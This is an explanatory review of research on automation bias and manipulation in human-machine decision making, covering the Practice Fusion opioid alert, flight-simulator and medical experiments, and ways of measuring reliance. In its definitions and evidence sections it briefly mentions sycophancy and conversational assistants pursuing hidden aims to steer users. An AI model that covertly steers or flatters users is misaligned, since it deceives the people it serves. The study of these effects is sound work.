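# Automation bias and manipulation in human-machine decision making: the documented evidence

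## What automation bias and manipulation are, and how reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency of people to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence they have, and to make mistakes as a result. An automated aid is any system that monitors, advises or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Examples are a cockpit alarm, a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a chatbot. Manipulation is a separate risk, in which the system steers the user towards an aim the user does not know of or would reject.

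*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a case of automation bias at a Canadian hospital. An elderly patient was admitted with new seizures, and the handwritten orders included 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug. The nurse who fetched the medicine saw that the patient's medication record and the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet disagreed, and trusted the screen. As a result, the patient swallowed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug. Staff caught the mistake only the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

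A well-documented case of manipulation comes from American medicine. Practice Fusion supplied electronic health record software to doctors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), the company admitted that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid maker. It had asked for nearly $1 million to build an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped to design it, but to doctors it looked like unbiased medical information. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, compared doctors who had adopted the software with doctors who used other products. While the alert ran, from July 2016 to spring 2019, the adopters made 5.9% more claims a year for long-acting opioids. The gap persisted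 after the company removed the alert, and was 11.6% from 2019 to 2021.

Automation bias occurs when a decision aid is wrong and the person fails to check it, as when the dispensing cabinet's screen showed diltiazem although the nurse had the correct drug on paper. Nobody had set up the cabinet to promote diltiazem. Manipulation occurs when the form of the aid's output serves to influence the person, as with Practice Fusion's alert, which worked as its designers intended. The two can occur together, since a doctor who seldom questions alerts is easier to manipulate through one, but they call for different evidence and probably different remedies.

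### The terms

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996, in research that began with aviation. In a 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...", meaning that people use the cue as a shortcut and skip checks they would otherwise make.

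The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter and the flight plan plainly disagree. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice from the aid despite contradictory evidence, as the nurse did. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on a series of experiments for NASA, counts it as a commission error whether people follow the aid without looking at anything else or see the contradiction and follow the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first behaviour "weak" automation bias and the second, which fits the nurse's mistake, "strong". They compare the weak form to negligence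 and the strong form to deference, in which the operator treats the machine as the higher authority.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Researchers disagree over whether it differs from automation bias at all. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, report the dispute and then use the two words interchangeably. There is a practical reason to keep them apart. Complacency concerns how often a person checks, and a complacent operator can go for years without a mistake if the system hardly ever fails. Automation bias shows up in the mistakes. (Why people stop checking is a further dispute, mainly between those who blame limited attention and those who blame too much trust.)

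People can also rely too little on an aid, as in algorithm aversion, where they reject its advice when following it would have been better. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it outperformed human judgement. Appropriate reliance lies between over-reliance and under-reliance. Romeo and Conti describe it as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise. Nobody can meet that standard if it is taken literally, because a person who always knew when the aid was wrong would have no use for it. A fairer standard is to follow the aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, as far as the person can tell the difference.

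As a working definition, manipulation is covert influence that steers a person towards an aim by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Philosophers and regulators disagree about its boundaries. Persuasion is open influence through reasons or evidence that the person can inspect. A drug company that sends a doctor a labelled advertisement is trying to persuade, but it is manipulating the doctor if it puts the same message into an alert that looks like neutral guidance.

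Three more terms apply mostly to conversational systems and the rules around them. A hidden aim is a goal that an assistant pursues in a conversation without the user's knowledge. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It falls between automation bias and manipulation because it influences people through something other than evidence but can arise without anyone intending it. Human oversight is an arrangement that relies on a person to catch and correct a system's errors. Automation bias weakens human oversight because it leads the person to miss those errors.

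### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest way to measure reliance is to compare the errors of people who have an automated aid with those of people who don't. In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew short simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the monitor could fail and that their other instruments were always accurate. The monitor failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. Neither group got a prompt on those six events, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the gap.

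On six other events the monitor gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the 88 events that the monitor announced correctly, and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how serious each error is, which these counts leave out. In a real cockpit, one missed warning could do more harm than a great many small slips.

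A baseline for commission errors is harder to measure, because a person without an aid cannot follow its bad advice. Researchers therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing the aid's advice. A negative consultation occurs when the person then changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

Suppose a doctor reads 50 scans alone and gets 40 right. She then sees the aid's advice, which is wrong on 10 of those 40, and she switches to the wrong answer on 3 of the 10. These 3 negative consultations are 6% of all scans, 7.5% of the scans she had right, and 30% of the scans on which the aid could have misled her. Because all three percentages describe the same behaviour, a reported rate of negative consultations means little unless the reader knows its denominator.

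Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the measure with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates in view. The rate of negative consultations was 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. In any study with two sittings, a few correct answers would turn wrong even without an aid, because people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer. Researchers can estimate how many by having a control group repeat the task unaided.

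A related method compares accuracy before and after advice, separately for right and wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 where it was incorrect. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6). These are net changes, so a reader who switches from right to wrong cancels out one who switches from wrong to right, and there can be many switches in both directions even when the net loss is small.

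For judgements that come as numbers, such as a tumour percentage or a risk score, researchers use the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and gives a final answer of 50, they have moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice and score 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

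Rosbach and colleagues describe where the measure fails. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and gives no value, although the agreement may well have made the person surer of the answer. If the first estimate is merely close to the advice, a small change can produce a large value. Someone who starts at 58, hears 60 and settles on 64 gets a weight of 3. Values above 1 mean that the person went past the advice, and values below 0 mean that the person moved away from it, perhaps out of distrust. Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1, which makes the statistics easier but can pull the average towards the middle and hide the real size of the effect.

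Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022 a variant that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It pays for this by losing the direction of the movement, as a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60 will show:

| Final answer | Weight of advice | Variant of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
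| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The variant gives the same score to a person who moves away from the advice, to 30, as to one who moves slightly towards it, to 45. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a statistical model that treats the final answer as a weighted mix of the first estimate and the advice. The AI's advice carried slightly less weight than the expert's own estimate, both with and without time pressure, but it carried more weight under time pressure than without it.

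Rosbach and colleagues cite a weight of 0.5, or moving halfway toward the advice, as a generally rational response to well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. People tend to move only about 0.3 of the way, but general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system averaged about 0.54. The 0.5 standard makes most sense when the adviser is about as accurate as the person. Moving halfway is too little if the adviser is much better and too much if the adviser is much worse, so the weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice without showing whether that amount is right.

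### When following the aid is reasonable

The other measures have the same gap. A person who accepts wrong advice has made an error, but the error alone doesn't show that their way of using the aid was bad.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a person working alone makes 20 errors and a decision aid makes 10. If the person always defers to the aid, they make 10 errors, half as many as they would alone, without checking anything. If they instead check the aid's answers, they might correct half of its 10 errors, which leaves 5, but wrongly overrule 5% of its 90 correct answers, which adds 4.5. The total is then 9.5 errors, half an error fewer than if they had always deferred.

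If the person wrongly overrules 6% of the correct answers instead of 5%, the total rises to 10.4 errors, and plain deference would have been better. Checking reduces errors only if the share of correct answers that the person wrongly overrules, divided by the share of wrong answers that the person catches, is smaller than the ratio of the aid's wrong answers to its right ones. Here that ratio is 10 to 90. As the aid improves, the person has to wrongly overrule a smaller share of its correct answers for checking to help. If the aid errs only once in 100 cases, the ratio is 1 to 99, and a person who still catches half of its errors must overrule fewer than about one correct answer in 200. An experimenter who looked only at the cases with wrong advice would report that the person with 9.5 errors had followed bad advice half the time.

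Medical Economics reported on an essay in the journal JAMA which argued, from data in medicine and other fields, that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. But deferring to a weak aid is a poor policy, and users can sometimes tell when an aid is weak. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then put six complex decisions to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw the system's plain recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with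 the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the advice. Comparing people with a policy of always deferring, as this study does, measures the quality of their reliance far better than counting how often they followed bad advice.

So calling reliance excessive requires a separate test of whether evidence available at the time, which the person could have checked with reasonable effort, should have raised doubt.

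The first half of the test is close to the original concept. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contradicting evidence as part of what automation bias means, so a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias only if something contradicts it, such as flight instruments that visibly disagree. The second half concerns the effort of checking. Romeo and Conti point to earlier work indicating that the harder it is to verify that an aid is working properly, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. Glancing at a gauge takes little effort, but repeating a full diagnosis for every patient would defeat the purpose of having the aid. The amount of checking that is reasonable also rises with the stakes, and there is no formula for it.

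The nurse clearly fails the test because the nurse had already seen the contradiction. Skitka's students also fail, because they had gauges in front of them that they knew were accurate. The doctors using Practice Fusion's software are harder to judge. Their training gave them some grounds for doubt, since the Department of Justice found that the company's alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, but the screen did not show who had paid for the alert.

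Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias. Their example is Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in the Gaza war, where analysts reportedly approved some targets after a few seconds. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use or misuse of the system, not automation bias. But researchers study workload and time pressure as causes of automation bias, so the exclusion could leave much of the problem outside the definition. It still seems right as a rule for assigning blame, because it holds the people who set up the work responsible for these errors.

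### What each kind of evidence can establish

Experiments give the best evidence of cause because the researcher decides who gets the aid, knows the correct answers and can plant an error at a chosen moment, or give an assistant a hidden aim and test whether it steers users toward it. Their figures are harder to apply to other settings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a well-known study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first 10 suggestions were always correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review rates the study's internal validity as strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because no real product was involved. An aid that errs in 30% of cases also gives its users many more chances to go wrong than a good one would, but more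 chances to notice that something is off.

Accident investigations provide detail that experiments lack. Investigators can often establish what the instruments showed, what the operator saw and how long there was to act, which are the facts needed to test whether reliance was excessive. The PSQH account of the nurse records the decisive fact, that the nurse noticed the discrepancy. But a collection of accidents, however large, cannot show how often such trust goes wrong, because nobody files an incident report when a nurse trusts the cabinet and the cabinet is right. Hindsight is also a problem, because a warning sign looks more obvious to someone who knows the outcome.

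Case records from courts, police forces and public agencies are also selective, because they contain only what someone discovered and thought worth pursuing. They are particularly useful for studying manipulation because their internal messages and admissions can document intent, which is often the hardest thing to prove. They need careful reading because they can contain both admissions and unproven allegations. In its announcement about Practice Fusion, the Department of Justice separates the conduct the company admitted in the criminal case from the civil claims, which it describes as allegations only, with no finding of liability.

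Data from systems in use show how people behave at full scale, with real stakes, when they do not know they are being studied. Li and Zhou used annual prescribing data from 2013 to 2021 to follow the same doctors before, during and after the alert, and found no significant difference between the two groups before 2015. The software was not assigned at random, so their result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have continued on parallel trends without the alert. They tested rival explanations where they could. For instance, if the effect had come from addicted patients returning for more, it should have faded among doctors who moved and saw new patients, but it did not. Yearly totals do not show whether a particular doctor read the alert, doubted it or had good reason to prescribe the drug anyway.

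## Experiments in flight simulators and control tasks

The founding experiments on automation bias used flight simulators, which can keep showing the accurate reading while the automated aid fails. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the best-known experiment.

### Students with a monitoring aid

The 80 students in Skitka's experiment each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, and half of them had the automated monitor. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If a student did not respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone without a prompt had to keep checking the gauges.

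Students with the monitor missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. Students with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Individuals differed a great deal. Skitka reports that 23.1% of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Overestimating the monitor's accuracy cannot explain these errors. The monitor announced 94% of events, but the students guessed on average that it had announced about 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. The monitor also did not clearly free them to do their other task better. Their joystick tracking was not significantly more accurate than that of the unaided students, and they rated the work as equally hard.

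In a questionnaire after the flights, students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Students who thought the monitor had given many wrong instructions tended to make fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka concludes from this last result that the students with the most faith in the monitor made the fewest, but the negative sign means that the sceptics did. Their scepticism may also have resulted from good performance, since a student who had caught several bad instructions would report more of them.

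### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that during the study's simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit's central alerting display falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had been reminded before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

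On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that a message on the alerting display was not enough to diagnose a fire. They wrote that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, although they had just shut one down on the message alone.

Part of the explanation may be what the pilots thought they had seen. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts that pilots "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, although those indicators had not been present. She calls this a phantom memory and suggests that experience can work against pilots here, because it teaches them what to expect. Because the pilots gave these accounts afterward, it is hard to tell whether they misread the instruments at the time or filled in the missing evidence later. The difference matters because an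 instruction to check will do little for a pilot who already believes he has checked.

The fire event also had no comparison group of pilots without the alerting display, and some pilots might have shut the engine down for other reasons. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with a comparison, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

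Mosier describes a later experiment in which pilots diagnosed a problem from cockpit indicators. When the indicators disagreed, the pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Time pressure made them search less thoroughly, miss relevant information and diagnose the problem less accurately, and it did more harm when the indicators conflicted.

### Whether a second person helps

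Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person reduces automation bias, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for problems while doing multiplication sums, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The automated monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

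On average, the crews and solo students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in the published version of the study. (Some groups also had special training, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors.)

The lack of improvement is surprising. If two people watch independently and each misses 31% of events, the average rate here, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Either the two students tended to miss the same things or each watched less carefully because the other was there. The sums will have distracted the second student too, as real duties would distract a co-pilot. NASA ran a companion experiment with professional pilots in two-person crews and also found automation bias, but it had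 no solo pilots for comparison.

### How the aid's error rate changes behaviour

In these experiments the aid failed occasionally and was otherwise dependable. Other researchers have varied how often it fails, and in what way.

Much of the later work on complacency builds on a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. They gave people several tasks at once and left one of them, watching for engine faults, to an automated system. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. People with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures. When people had only the automated system to watch, they caught its failures easily.

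Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared aids that made different kinds of error. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To decide whether the system had failed, they had to compare the gauge's value with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 system failures but sounded on 32 of the 40 occasions when nothing was wrong. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with an alarm knew whether it was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

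The alarm that missed most failures caused hardly any omission errors, because the students caught 95% of the failures it missed. With the other imperfect alarm, they went along with 35% of the false alarms. Both rates are well below those in Skitka's experiments:

| Experiment | Problems missed when the aid was silent | Wrong instructions or false alarms followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students working alone with the monitor | 41% | 65% |
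| Skitka, crews and solo students | 31% | 54% |
| Dixon and colleagues, unreliable alarms | 5% | 35% |

The tasks differed in many ways, including the time allowed for a response, so the table is a rough comparison. But it fits the idea that people watch closely when they expect an aid to fail and relax when it usually works. An aid that fails most of the time may therefore cause less automation bias than a good one, but that does not make it a better aid. The students who got false alarms were significantly worse at telling real failures from normal readings than the students with no aid, and the students whose alarm missed failures were no better than the unaided group.

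Repeated false alarms also made students distrust the alarm's silence. The alarm that sounded too often never missed a real failure, so students had no need to check the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet even during silent periods, they tracked worse with the joystick than students who had the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge anyway.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses. Wickens and Colcombe came to nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2007 paper, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Their student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the warning system made 10 misses and 10 false alarms across 80 aircraft, and in the other, 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots responded less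 readily to the second system's warnings, but their accuracy and tracking both improved.

The two results may be compatible. In Dixon's experiment 44% of the alarms were false, compared with 28% in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment. A moderate number of false alarms may be acceptable if it means fewer misses, while a very large number makes people doubt the alarm altogether. Neither experiment tested how many is too many. That will depend partly on how rare real problems are, because a sensitive alarm for a very rare event will be wrong most of the times it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the alarms may be false.

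### Why people stop checking

Skitka favors the explanation that people take a mental shortcut because checking takes effort and the aid is usually right. A rival explanation is that people look at the other evidence but discount it. Skitka tried to distinguish between the two by giving written scenarios to 200 students in three groups.

In one scenario, the student is flying a twin-engine aircraft and hears a bang. The computer shows that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, with different reliability figures for the computer and the gauges. A score of +1 meant always following the computer, and −1 meant always following the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant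 gave averages just as close to zero.

Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people fail to look at the other evidence. Under the definitions used by Jovchevski and colleagues, most of these errors would then be cases of weak automation bias. The conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios support it only weakly, because the airline pilots also gave sensible answers on paper right after shutting down a healthy engine. The scenarios also stated how reliable each source was, which does not happen in a cockpit.

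The scenarios did reveal another cause of error, a preference for taking action whichever source suggested it. In the nuclear scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it recommended an emergency shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when those pointed to one (−0.38). In the simulator experiments, the wrong advice always recommended an action, while the gauges generally implied either no action or a different one. Some of the commission errors there may therefore reflect this preference, which could have arisen without a computer. A preference for action doesn't explain omission errors, so the difference in their rates (41% against 3%) is cleaner evidence that the aid itself changed behaviour.

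Another explanation is shared responsibility. People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat an automated aid as a member of the group. The link between off-loading responsibility and errors in Skitka's first experiment fits this explanation well, although it is only a correlation. The crew experiment is harder to interpret because a second person should have increased errors by diluting responsibility further, but should also have reduced them by providing a second check, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Direct evidence from pilots is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked more and made fewer errors, but imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference.

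In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly developed separately, and proposed a single model for both, centred on limited attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The 1993 experiment supports this conclusion, because people caught the failures easily when they had nothing else to do.

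Being busy cannot be the whole cause, because Skitka's unaided students had the same joystick task and missed only 3% of the events. If the attention account is right, the monitor must have led the aided students to shift some attention from the gauges to something else. One would expect that to improve their joystick tracking, but Skitka found no significant improvement. Dixon's results fit the account better, since the students with unreliable alarms tracked worse than those with no alarm, as they would if the gauge was taking up more of their attention.

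Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task and nothing else competes for their attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found this in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of earlier experiments. They screened 890 papers and kept 40, of which 6 came from health care. They included only studies in which people could have checked the aid and done the task themselves. In single tasks, the bias typically occurred when people were making a diagnosis and checking the aid's answer was complicated. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the bias depends on total mental load, which can come from juggling several tasks or from one task that is laborious to verify. They also warned that studies reported the bias in very different ways and that few tested it against a control group.

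*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a later experiment in which participants made both omission and commission errors when the software's alerts were wrong. Neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of errors, which does not support the simple idea that extra load makes them more common. In related work, Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people with decision support checked prescriptions less than people without it, and that less checking was associated with more errors when the support was wrong.

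The effort of correcting an error may matter as well as the effort of finding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. People in that position may notice an error and still leave it uncorrected.

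Skitka's figures are also evidence that effort is not a complete explanation. Students had to keep glancing at the gauges for over an hour to catch events that the monitor did not announce, but needed only one glance to catch a wrong instruction, just after the monitor had drawn their attention to the problem. If effort were the only cause, wrong instructions should have been the easier errors to avoid, yet students followed 65% of them and missed only 41% of the unannounced events. The two kinds of error probably have partly different causes, with inattention more important for omissions, and expectation and a preference for action more important for commissions. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue more generally that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that people who use the term too readily tend to prescribe training for problems that training may not fix.

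### How far the results apply outside the simulator

Most participants in these experiments were students, many of them taking part for course credit, and they had little reason to care how well they did on a simulated task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers experiments with AI systems that explain their output, suggests that the choice of participants and tasks matters. Several of the studies that found automation bias gave unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, to online workers, who have an incentive to finish quickly. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, and all four studies that found none also used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The airline pilots are an important exception, because they were experts at a realistic task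 and nearly all of them acted on the false warning.

The number of failures is also a problem. With only six events of each kind, one extra error raises a student's error rate by 17 percentage points, so the individual figures are rough. Twelve failures in little more than an hour is also far more than any airline would tolerate from a cockpit system, and real operators may work for months without seeing one. If people relax as an aid becomes more dependable, the simulator experiments could understate how often they would miss a rare failure in real work.

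Operators may also be slow to notice when a good aid gets worse. In the 2024 study *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, people classified vessels with an automated aid. The study raises the possibility that busy operators stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. Its participants had only one task, so the idea still needs a direct test.

No one in a simulator is in danger. Real danger could make people check more carefully, but emergencies also bring time pressure, which made Mosier's pilots less thorough. Since neither shutting down a healthy engine nor leaving a burning one running causes harm in a simulator, the experiments cannot show how pilots would weigh those two risks with passengers on board.

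## Experiments with doctors given wrong advice

In a flight simulator, an accurate gauge can show that the automated aid is wrong. Doctors who receive wrong advice about a scan or a set of symptoms rarely have such clear evidence against it, and have to find the contrary evidence by interpreting the case itself. Medical experiments therefore test whether professionals keep to their own sound judgement after an aid suggests something else. Most of them also test people who would receive such advice at work, which many of the simulator studies did not.

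The aids in these experiments were wrong through their own faults or because researchers had altered their output, and none had a hidden aim.

### The pooled estimate from early decision aids

The best-known figure for the effect of wrong advice in medicine is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Rosbach and colleagues credit it to Lyell and Coiera, but it comes from an earlier systematic review. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that includes the review, pooled four studies in which a control group worked without the aid.

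In three of the studies, by Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009), participants read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Some also saw an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, by Sowan (2006), nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

| Study | Errors with the faulty aid | Errors without it | Relative risk |
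|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The 26% is a relative increase; errors rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%. These were hard cases that people often got wrong on their own, and about four-fifths of the errors in the aided groups would probably have happened without the advice. A study that reports only how often doctors were wrong after bad advice can therefore make the advice look far more harmful than it was.

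The four results agree fairly well, although only Hillson's and Southern's are statistically significant on their own. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every reading as independent even though the same people made several of them. In Tsai's study, for example, 30 physicians made 360 readings. Sowan's study also fits the group poorly, since a computer-generated order is something to check and hardly counts as advice.

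The errors could have had serious consequences. In Southern's study, 17 of 56 junior doctors who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it.

Goddard prefers to count negative consultations. Four studies in the review reported rates of 6% to 11%, the range with which Rosbach and colleagues compared their own result. Friedman (1999) found that doctors switched from a right to a wrong diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained a right one in 12%. Berner (2003) counted 21 harmful switches in 272 cases, or 8%.

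In Westbrook's 2005 study, clinicians answered 29% of questions correctly before they used the system and 50% afterwards, but 7% of their answers went from right to wrong, nearly one in four of those that were right at first. McKibbon (2006) found the highest rate of such switches, 11%, among physicians who looked up answers in electronic resources they chose themselves, so wrong advice from an automated aid may not explain all of the switches. None of the four studies had a control group for them, and most reported them only in passing.

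### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Before modern AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on an image. The studies of it that Goddard reviewed had mixed results. In four, inaccurate marks made readers worse both at finding disease and at recognising healthy images. In another four, readers with the software found more disease but raised more false alarms. A few tested for automation bias and found none. Moberg, who ran one of these in 2001, explained that the software's false marks mostly fell on things a human would not have mistaken for disease, so readers could easily dismiss them. If that is right, aids are most dangerous when they make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

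The mammography experiment with a supposed AI product, whose first 10 suggestions were all correct, produced much more dramatic figures. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The percentages show how often they chose the right category:

| Radiologists | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
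|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists misjudged about 10 of the 12 images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, and very experienced ones misjudged 6 or 7. When the suggestion was correct, the groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, so a hospital that checked its radiologists' work only while the AI was performing well would have had trouble telling inexperienced radiologists from very experienced ones.

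The experiment had no unaided readings, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult anyway. But accuracy fell by 37 points in the very experienced group and by 60 in the inexperienced group, and the choice of images is unlikely to explain drops that large. When the AI suggested too high a category, the inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either other group to follow it. Such errors could send healthy women for further tests.

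An aid can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* includes evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer. This corresponds to the omission errors in the simulator.

Jabbour and colleagues tested a larger group, 457 clinicians, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Image explanations, which are meant to show what a prediction is based on, did little to help. They can reveal an error only to a user who knows what the prediction should have been based on.

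The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is milder and in some ways more realistic, because it used a working AI system with its natural mistakes. The system was highly accurate on about half of the image patches and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an expert's estimate as correct if it correctly placed the share of tumour cells above or below 25%, the minimum needed for a common type of DNA test.

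The 28 experts made 560 assessments with the AI's help. In 67 of them, the expert followed the AI's advice and moved an estimate across the 25% threshold. These switches corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, and the 38 negative consultations are the study's 7%. Yet the AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. Both results can hold because small improvements on many images reduce the average error without moving an estimate across the threshold. If a hospital uses the 25% threshold to decide on treatment, the 38 harmful switches matter more than the lower average error.

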